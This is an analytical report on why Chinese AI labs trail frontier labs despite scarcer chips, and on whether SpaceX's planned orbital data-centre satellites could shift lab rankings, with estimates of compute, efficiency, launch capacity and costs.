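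Fleet size is only a rough guide to R, because labs decide how much compute to put into each model. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens and estimates that pretraining took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, a level most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, and a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. It is about four times Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5, released six months earlier, so Moonshot has been quickly increasing the size of its training runs despite its shortage of chips.

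### Efficient design

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, for each token. It sends the token to 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. DeepSeek-V3 used 5.5% of its parameters for each token, and LongCat 2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, uses about 3%. Training LongCat took roughly 10^25 FLOP, and would have taken 33 times as much if it had used every parameter for every token.

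The actual saving is smaller than 33-fold, because a model that used all its parameters would also have been more capable. American labs can also build models that use only a fraction of their parameters, and an efficient design shortens the Chinese labs' lag only if the leading labs' designs are less efficient. The leading labs don't publish enough detail for outsiders to compare.

Comparing Moonshot with Amazon provides some evidence that Moonshot uses its compute well. Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, scored 323 on the Progress Index in December and was 177 days behind the closed frontier. That is almost three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips. But Amazon hasn't said how many of those chips the Ergo team had, and most of the money it makes from them comes from renting them out.

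### Catching up costs less than leading

A lab that follows another knows that a result is possible and often roughly how to get it, so it can avoid dead ends that the leader had to explore. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure part of this advantage. For each of a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, it tracks how fast the smallest amount of training compute any model had used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

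For a follower, this rate can replace the frontier's sixfold efficiency gain in the lag formula. If the follower's compute also grows fourfold a year, g rises from 24 to 80. The lag then falls from 4.7 to 3.4 months for R = 3.5, and from 8.3 to 6.0 months for R = 9. Followers' faster efficiency gains could therefore account for a month or two of the difference.

One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 accounted for the result. Both models used a lot of compute for their capabilities, so later models that matched them looked extremely efficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached about the same level as Grok 3 a week later with far less compute, and a week is too short for methods to have improved that much. But when the author left both models out, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

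The critic's other objection is stronger. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few models. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40-fold a year. But it cost more to run because it wrote much more for each answer.

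### Distillation

Part of this progress may come from training on the outputs of leading labs' models. In April 2025 members of Congress accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to pretrain LongCat. Distillation on this scale can't replace a large pretraining run. It could still be valuable afterwards, when a lab teaches its model to reason, write code and use tools, because a few million good examples make a big difference at that stage.

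The accusations don't show how much the labs gained from distillation. Measuring this would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and no Chinese lab has published such a comparison. Distillation also can't fully explain Moonshot's success, since American companies with more chips, such as Amazon, could learn from other labs' open-weight models and still fell further behind.

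### Nvidia chips, at home and abroad

Chinese labs have never depended only on Chinese chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies have remote access to about a million H100e in foreign clouds in 2026. That is 12 times the capacity of Horinger, and more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. An October forecast put the figure at 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the nine-to-one ratio counts chips by the country they are in, it greatly exaggerates the shortage Chinese labs face.

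Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, says Chinese labs use smuggled chips as well as rented ones. American policy on legal exports has changed repeatedly. Feith recounts that the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as sending mixed signals, because Congress was becoming more interested in restricting remote access to chips just as the government reopened sales.

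The H200 would be useful to a Chinese lab even though Nvidia has newer chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that clusters of the newer Blackwell chips have only a 1.5-fold advantage in training, so a lab could match one with H200s by spending 50% more. But the Chinese government has been reluctant to allow imports of H200s. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that officials told labs to use Chinese chips for inference while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research.

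Export controls also affect a country's whole industry more than any one model, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues. By Cunningham's estimates, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do a pretraining run the size of K3's in about five days. A lab can find that much compute even in a country with a severe shortage. The shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve. Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions in July because it lacked serving capacity.

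### What Huawei's chips can do

According to Cunningham, Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is about right for inference but not for training. Inference often depends on how fast a chip can move data through its memory, and by that measure one Nvidia GB300 matches about three to five Huawei Ascends. For training, which needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips, one GB300 matches eight to ten.

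It therefore makes sense for a lab to serve its customers on Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training. Cunningham puts demand for DeepSeek's models at 3–10 trillion tokens a day, not counting its free chatbot. The 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11–17 trillion a day if most of the traffic went to the smaller V4 Flash. In December, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, TechNode reported. Huawei chips can also generate the practice attempts that take up most of the time in reinforcement learning.

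Meituan went further and trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. It said these had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. At 30% utilisation, and allowing for failures, the run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan had to adapt the model to the hardware, for example by storing common patterns of tokens in a 135-billion-parameter table to reduce computation. LongCat was competent but well below the frontier, at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

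Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the final training run of a model like K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. That run might use a fifth or less of the project's total compute, so a lab would have to keep a cluster of that size for many months. Epoch AI describes the software tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to use Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

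### Tests that favour followers

The lag may be longer than it looks. When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but it scored below both on the independent Intelligence Index. Labs choose tests that suit their models, and followers also have the advantage of knowing which tests the leaders have made famous.

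*How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests. This corresponds to an effective advantage for the leaders of 8- to 14-fold with g = 24, or 3.3- to 4.5-fold with g = 6. Both ranges are at least close to the estimates of R in the table. If the private tests are the better measure, Chinese labs are roughly as far behind as their hardware would suggest, and special efficiency or distillation is little needed to explain their results.

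The private tests cover fewer models and a narrower set of skills, so they aren't conclusive. Still, benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' abilities and a small hardware gap between individual labs could each do more than any clever method to explain why Chinese labs seem to keep close with less hardware.

### Why matching a leader is easier than passing one

In June 2026 the AI company Doubleword projected in *Prediction* (2026) that open models' lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero around 3 December if it kept shrinking along the same line. Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind on that date, though on a different measure, the Progress Index. But Doubleword also noted that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was flat, at just under five months.

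The lag has shrunk since 2024. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measured it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a lab that is catching up won't necessarily overtake the leader, because most of what helps a follower stops working once it catches up. It can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, copy a method nobody has found, or aim at a score nobody has reached.

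The follower's methods also have to be more efficient as the leader's compute advantage grows. If the leader has 3.5 times the compute and g is 24, a follower whose methods are 1.6 times as efficient as the leader's will be three months behind. To pass the leader, its methods have to be more than 3.5 times as efficient. If the leader has nine times the compute, the follower's methods have to be about 4 times as efficient to be three months behind, and more than 9 times as efficient to pass. The leader's larger fleet also helps it find new methods. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute lets a lab do research about 1.9 times as fast, if its models are equally good.

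Closed labs also keep finding new tasks that their models can do, which, according to the newsletter Interconnects, leaves open labs in "perpetual catch-up".

### The rule on remote access

A new American rule should help show how much rented chips matter. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule applies to data centres outside China, where Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

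Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a lab is two months behind on the day of each release and releases a model every six months. Just before the next release it is eight months behind, so its average lag is five months. If it released a model once a year instead, its average lag would be eight months.

Less compute would also leave each model further behind. Halving a lab's training compute doubles R, which adds 2.6 months to the lag if g is 24 and 4.6 months if g is 6. Some observers expect a larger effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. A lab would have to lose about 80% of its training compute if g is 24, or 60% if g is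 6, for hardware alone to lengthen its lag from three months to nine. A lab that rents most of its chips could lose that much, but it could move some of the work to Huawei chips.

The results will be hard to interpret, because American labs are trying to stop distillation at the same time. If Chinese labs fall to nine months behind, either change could be the cause. If they stay three or four months behind and the government enforces the rule, it would mean that they can manage without much distillation or many rented chips. The first models released after the rule may not be a fair test, because labs will have trained them partly on chips they rented before it.

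## Whether data centres in orbit would change the ranking

SpaceX plans to put AI chips in orbit on a satellite called AI1. *Starmind*, the company's page on the project, describes a spacecraft 20 metres high with a wingspan of 70 metres. Its chips will draw 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average, and the design yields 70 kilowatts per tonne. AI1 will send its results by laser to SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, which will pass them to the ground.

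The American communications regulator, the FCC, licensed up to a million of these satellites on 25 November 2026, according to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), a briefing for the satellite industry. Canales, who used to work for a company that opposed the licence, expects SpaceX to get no further than a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet.

SpaceX plans to launch the first AI1 in late 2027 with a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. On the ground, an NVL72 is a single server rack with 72 GPUs. By Epoch AI's power figures, 72 of the older GB200s need 150 kilowatts, which equals AI1's peak power, and provide about 180 H100e of computing power. The newer chips should provide more computing power.

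Starship, the rocket meant to carry the satellites, has reached orbit twice. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that it first did so on 28 September 2026, after 13 suborbital test flights. One of the upper stage's six engines failed on the way up, and SpaceX announced that it would not try for orbit, then reversed that decision. Starship reached orbit again on 13 November, but SpaceX called off its attempt to catch the booster, which came down in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has not yet recovered a booster of the current version, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). It recovered three of an earlier version and flew two of them again.

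### Sunlight and heat

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the sun. Panels that convert 22% of it produce about 300 watts per square metre, so generating 150 kilowatts takes about 500 square metres of panels. That area would fit on a spacecraft of AI1's dimensions.

AI1 will fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, which stays at the same angle to the sun all year because the Earth's bulge at the equator turns the orbit's plane by about one degree a day. If the orbit follows the line between day and night, the satellite is in sunlight almost all the time. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, says that a panel in orbit produces eight times as much electricity as one on the ground. SpaceX claims a fivefold gain.

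Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside the chips. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it from a panel. For a panel that radiates from both sides, the heat shed per square metre is:

2 × ε × σ × T⁴ = 2 × 0.9 × (5.67 × 10^−8) × 330⁴ ≈ 1,210 watts

Here T is the panel's temperature in kelvins (330 K is 57°C), ε is its emissivity, which compares it with a perfect radiator, and σ is a physical constant. At this rate, radiating 120 kilowatts takes about 100 square metres of panel. The panel also absorbs heat from the Earth and from stray sunlight. If it absorbed 200 watts per square metre, its area would have to be about 120 square metres. A hotter panel can be smaller. At 350 K the area falls to 78 square metres before counting absorbed heat, but the coolant reaches the chips at a higher temperature.

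So the radiator can be much smaller than the solar panels, and the laws of physics don't rule AI1 out. Weight is a harder problem. At 70 kilowatts per tonne, the whole satellite can weigh only 1.7 or 2.1 tonnes, depending on whether SpaceX means average or peak power. A 100-square-metre radiator would weigh half a tonne at a hypothetical 5 kilograms per square metre, or a full tonne at 10. The satellite also has to carry its solar panels, chips, lasers and thrusters.

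SpaceX says its design cuts the power needed for cooling to about a tenth. This is plausible because the satellite needs pumps for its liquid coolant but no chillers or cooling towers. However, this saves only electricity, which is a fairly small part of a data centre's cost.

### Radiation and repair

Charged particles in orbit flip bits in memory and gradually damage chips. In tests published in November 2025, Google fired protons at one of its AI chips. The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to show irregularities only after nearly three times the dose that Google expects a shielded chip to receive in five years. Ordinary AI chips may therefore last long enough, though with some errors.

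A flipped bit does less harm in inference than in training. During inference it may spoil one answer, and the satellite can run the request again. In a large training run it can corrupt the parameters that every chip shares, so the lab has to detect the error and go back to a saved copy.

A technician can replace a failed GPU in a data centre on the ground, but nobody can replace a broken part on AI1, so the operator has to carry spares or lose the capacity. One of the cost models that NSDPI describes assumes that 9% of GPUs fail. If that is an annual rate, only 62% would still work after five years. Chips also become obsolete in about that time, so SpaceX would have to launch a whole new fleet every five or six years.

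### Why inference suits separate satellites

A satellite needs a complete copy of the model and a few kilobytes of text to answer a user's question. Grok 4.7 has about 2.1 trillion parameters, which take up 2.1 terabytes at 8 bits each. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 13 terabytes of fast memory, so each satellite carrying one of these racks could serve users without exchanging data with its neighbours. If one failed, the others would take over its traffic.

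One satellite wouldn't have enough memory to train a model of the same size. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also store the adjustments they are making, so Grok 4.7 would need about 34 terabytes. One satellite would also be far too slow, taking almost 60 years to do 10^26 FLOP with 180 H100e at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

If the training run is spread over many satellites, they have to combine their adjustments to the model at every step. For a model with 2.1 trillion parameters in 16-bit format, the adjustments take up 4.2 terabytes. SpaceX has quoted up to 200 gigabits per second for a Starlink laser, and at that speed a satellite needs 168 seconds to send them once. In a typical data centre each GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection, so a rack of 72 can send the same data in 1.2 seconds. A training step often takes only a few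 seconds, so satellites with one such laser each would spend most of their time waiting.

NSDPI reaches the opposite conclusion and expects orbital data centres to serve training first, because training can tolerate delays that would annoy a user. Training can tolerate delays between the satellite and the ground, but large runs are difficult because of the traffic between chips. The argument holds better for models small enough to train on one satellite. Starcloud, an American start-up, has already done this on a tiny scale. It launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, ran Google's Gemma model on it and then became the first company to train a language model in orbit, The Next Web reports.

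SpaceX's prospectus fits the view that inference comes first. It defines an AI compute satellite as one that performs "data analysis, inference, or other machine learning" work, while it describes Colossus II as part of a single training cluster.

Satellites limited to inference could still help a lab train its models. They could produce the practice attempts for reinforcement learning and send them down as text, which a cluster on the ground could use to update the model. They could also generate synthetic data or run small experiments. Most importantly, serving customers from orbit would free chips on the ground. If half of a lab's fleet was serving customers and satellites took over all of that work, the lab could double the compute it uses for everything else.

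### Google's close formations

With Project Suncatcher, Google is trying to make large training runs possible in orbit. Its 2025 design study proposes a formation of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. The satellites would fly this close together because a laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a more distant receiver catches less of its light. Over short distances, enough light arrives for the fast optical equipment that data centres already use. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers carried 800 gigabits per second in each direction.

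The satellites in such a formation constantly move relative to one another because each follows a slightly different orbit. Google calculated that modest corrections would keep them in place, but NSDPI warns that flying so close together raises the risk of collisions within the group. Google and the satellite company Planet Labs planned to test the hardware on two prototypes in early 2027.

If each of the 81 satellites had 180 H100e, like an AI1 with GB200s, the formation would have about 14,600 in total. In 90 days at 30% utilisation it could do 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Cunningham's estimate for the pretraining of Kimi K3. Formations could therefore train useful models if the links between satellites worked as well as those in data centres on the ground. A run on the scale expected for Grok 5, about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, would need nearly 40 formations to finish in the same time, and the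 links between them would be slower than the links within each one.

### What it takes to match Colossus 2

Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September 2026. About 7,900 AI1 satellites, averaging 120 kilowatts each, would supply as much. They would weigh 16,900 tonnes if SpaceX's power-to-mass ratio refers to peak power, or 13,500 tonnes if it refers to average power. *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (Eka, 2026) reports that SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025 and that the whole world launches about 3,000 tonnes a year.

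The number of Starship flights needed depends on how much each one can carry. SpaceX designed the rocket to carry 100 tonnes. On each of its two orbital flights, it carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, which weighed roughly 52 tonnes in total, based on the usual estimate of about two tonnes each.

| Payload per flight | Flights for 13,500 tonnes | Flights for 16,900 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 52 tonnes (carried so far) | 260 | 325 |
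| 100 tonnes (design) | 135 | 169 |

The folded satellites may also fill the payload bay before they reach the weight limit, which would mean more flights.

Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared at three sites. At 100 tonnes each, those launches could put the equivalent of Colossus 2 in orbit in about a year, but only if Starship carried nothing else. Starship's two orbital flights were 46 days apart. At that pace, the 135 to 169 flights needed would take 17 to 21 years. SpaceX needs Starship to fly far more often, and it can hardly do that without reusing both stages.

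SpaceX's long-term target of 100 gigawatts a year is about a hundred times larger. Meeting it would take more than 800,000 AI1 satellites a year, which would use up the company's licence for a million satellites in 14 months. The target also assumes 100 kilowatts per tonne, but AI1 provides only 70. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh 1.4 million tonnes instead of one million and take about 14,300 flights to launch.

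### The cost compared with a site on the ground

Canales reviewed four independent cost models. In the most favourable, computing in orbit costs about 50% more than on the ground, and in the least favourable it costs more than three times as much. The gap is much larger in a model by the engineer Andrew McCalip, which NSDPI describes in detail. In that model, one gigawatt costs $16.6 billion over five years on the ground and $135.6 billion in orbit, excluding the chips.

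McCalip's orbital figure assumes satellites like the Starlink V2 mini, at 37 watts per kilogram and $22 per watt, with sunlight for only 60% of each orbit and a launch price of $1,600 per kilogram. If launch cost $1 per kilogram, the figure would fall to $58.9 billion, still 3.5 times the cost on the ground, so no launch price is low enough for that satellite to break even.

AI1 should do better, because it produces almost twice as much power per kilogram and gets nearly constant sunlight. A rough version of the calculation for one gigawatt of AI1 satellites is:

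break-even launch price = (ground cost − development − satellite hardware) / mass

McCalip's figure for the ground cost is $16.6 billion, development costs $1 billion and the mass is 14,300 tonnes. The answer depends on what the satellites cost to build, which SpaceX hasn't disclosed.

| Satellite hardware, per watt | Break-even launch price, per kilogram |
|---|---|
| $5 | $740 |
| $10 | $390 |
| $15 | $40 |
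| $22 | none |

These prices are somewhat too favourable to orbit, because the calculation ignores broken chips and ageing solar panels. Eka gives $1,400 per kilogram for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy and a target of less than $185 for Starship. At $185, SpaceX would have to build AI1 for about $13 per watt, excluding the chips. The satellite's cost therefore matters at least as much as the launch cost.

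McCalip's scenario for a cheaper orbital data centre requires several improvements together: launches at $30 per kilogram, hardware at $10 per watt, 100 watts per kilogram, 80% sunlight and far fewer failures. The five-year cost would then be $15.4 billion, slightly less than that of the ground site. NSDPI calls that launch price ambitious even for 2040.

Launch prices could fall to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, according to a more optimistic estimate in Google's study. At that price, launching AI1 would cost about $570 per kilowatt for each year of a five-year life. Power for American data centres costs between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt a year, so launch could cost no more than electricity does now, though the buyer would also have to pay for the satellite.

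SpaceX's ability to build cheaply on the ground weakens the case for orbit. McCalip assumes a construction cost of $12.50 per watt, whereas the deleted line in SpaceX's draft prospectus implied $2.70 for Colossus II. At $2.70 per watt, the ground site would cost about $6.8 billion instead of $16.6 billion. To compete with that, even satellites costing $5 per watt would need a launch price below about $60 per kilogram.

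A lab that couldn't get more power on the ground at any price might build in orbit despite the higher cost. If it had paying customers, it could afford to spend twice as much on the building and power supply, since chips are the largest expense both on the ground and in orbit. At NSDPI's price of $27,000 to $40,000 per H100, a gigawatt of them costs $19–28 billion. A shorter working life in orbit would therefore be expensive, because the owner would have to buy new chips sooner.

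### Power or chips

Orbital data centres would relieve a shortage of power but not of chips. Matching Colossus 2 with AI1 satellites would take about 570,000 GPUs, which SpaceX would have to buy from Nvidia for now. A satellite adds to SpaceX's compute only if the chips on board would otherwise have had no power.

Musk's plans for data centres on the ground suggest that SpaceX won't be in that position soon. He hopes to have 15 to 20 gigawatts of power and cooling there by the end of 2027, when the first AI1 is due. To supply 15 gigawatts from orbit, SpaceX would need 125,000 satellites and about 2,700 flights carrying 100 tonnes each. If the ground sites are ready on time, satellites will be a small addition for years. If a shortage of gas turbines or permits delays them, orbit becomes more valuable, but Starship and AI1 would still have to be on time.

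The energy used by the rockets isn't a serious objection. Eka estimates that one launch burns methane containing about 14 gigawatt-hours of energy. A full load of AI1 satellites would generate that much in three or four months.

SpaceX's answer to the chip shortage is Terafab, its project with Tesla. SpaceX lists AI chips, launch mass and power as the three constraints on reaching gigawatts in orbit. According to SpaceWar, optimistic valuations of the company assume that Terafab's D3 chip will close a gap of five to six generations in manufacturing technology. A new factory takes about five years to reach volume production, so Terafab is unlikely to supply many orbital chips before the early 2030s. If it succeeds, SpaceX will have its own chips, its own rockets and a place to run the chips. No rival has all three, and the combination would threaten other labs far more than AI1 with Nvidia's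 GPUs would.

Money is also limited. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company expected to spend $35–40 billion on capital investments in the fourth quarter, about double the third. If it buys satellites that cost more than ground capacity, it will have less money left for ground capacity.

### Who would use the capacity

Capacity in orbit wouldn't necessarily help Grok. A satellite that is best at inference is most useful to a lab with many customers, and Anthropic has far more demand for inference than SpaceXAI. Anthropic and Google already rent SpaceX's chips on the ground. If SpaceX rented out its satellites on similar terms, it would earn income, but the renter would get the compute.

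SpaceX says its AI1 satellite supports "compute modules from any provider", which could in principle include a rival's chips, such as Google's TPUs. Google would then get the benefits of computing in orbit without finishing Suncatcher.

Other companies also want to build data centres in orbit. David (2026) reports in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* that the FCC is reviewing further proposals. Starcloud had raised $170 million by March 2026, and its next satellite was to have 200 kilowatts of power and run at about $0.05 per kilowatt-hour. SpaceX's control of launches would give it an advantage over other satellite operators, but little leverage over a lab that keeps its data centres on the ground.

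### China's orbital projects

China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has AI hardware in orbit. ADA Space and the state-backed Zhejiang Lab launched its first 12 satellites in May 2025. Together, the satellites can do about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, which is only 2.5 H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The full constellation of about 2,800 satellites should reach 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 500 H100e, which is less computing power than three AI1s with GB200s would have.

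These satellites do a different job from AI1. They analyse images and other data in orbit so they can send down results instead of raw files. NSDPI describes the project as part of a broader Chinese military and intelligence strategy. The project could matter a good deal in that role without giving DeepSeek or Moonshot any useful training compute.

China also has larger plans. In November 2025 a Beijing institute proposed an orbital data centre of more than one gigawatt, 700 to 800 kilometres up, by 2035. In January 2026 CASC, the main state-owned space contractor, said it would build "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure in space under its five-year plan. At AI1's ratio of mass to power, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 14,300 tonnes, almost five times the mass the world now launches in a year.

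Even if China manages this, it would help its labs little, because they are short of chips, not electricity, and each chip put in orbit is one fewer on the ground. Better domestic chips or continued access to foreign ones would help them much more over the next few years.

### When orbit could affect the ranking

SpaceX says its Gigasat factory in Bastrop, Texas, could support deploying thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027", but its prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest start. The licence allows much more time, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

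| FCC deadline | Satellites in operation | Capacity at 120 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 0.12 megawatts |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 gigawatts |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 gigawatts |

These are conditions for keeping the licence, so they don't predict when SpaceX will launch. But the company can't yet use most of the licence, because it has to file a final plan for disposing of dead satellites before it deploys any above 600 kilometres. Four of the six altitude bands are above that height, and Canales finds that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of the satellites in them.

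In an optimistic case, Starship makes all 145 launches that regulators allow each year from the start of 2029, each carrying 100 tonnes, and half of the launches carry AI1 satellites. That would add about 0.4 gigawatts a year, so the satellites would match today's Colossus 2, at about one gigawatt, in the spring of 2031. By then one gigawatt will be a small share of a leading fleet. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the low double digits of gigawatts.

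For a lab with 10 gigawatts, another gigawatt is 10% more compute. By the lag formula from the comparison with Chinese labs, that is worth 11 days of progress if effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year, and 19 days if it grows sixfold. Either gain is less than one point on the ECI, which is too small to detect.

When effective compute at the frontier grows 24-fold a year, a lab needs about 2.2 times a rival's effective compute to lead by three months. If two labs each had 10 gigawatts on the ground, one would need another 12 gigawatts in orbit, or 100,000 AI1 satellites, to gain that lead. SpaceX has to reach 100,000 satellites by November 2035 to keep its licence, and rivals' fleets will almost certainly have grown well past 10 gigawatts before then.

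Musk's own schedule is much faster. By early 2031, SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity each year than exists on Earth. If Earth's capacity were still only 25 gigawatts, the company would have to launch about 208,000 AI1s in a year, on some 4,500 flights, or 12 a day. It would need permission for about 30 times as many launches as regulators have cleared.

Orbital capacity is therefore very unlikely to affect the ranking of labs before 2031. A measurable effect is more realistic in the mid-2030s, and only if SpaceX reuses both stages of Starship routinely, builds AI1 cheaply and finds enough chips. The first useful evidence should come in 2028, when the first satellites will have been running long enough to show how many of their chips fail.
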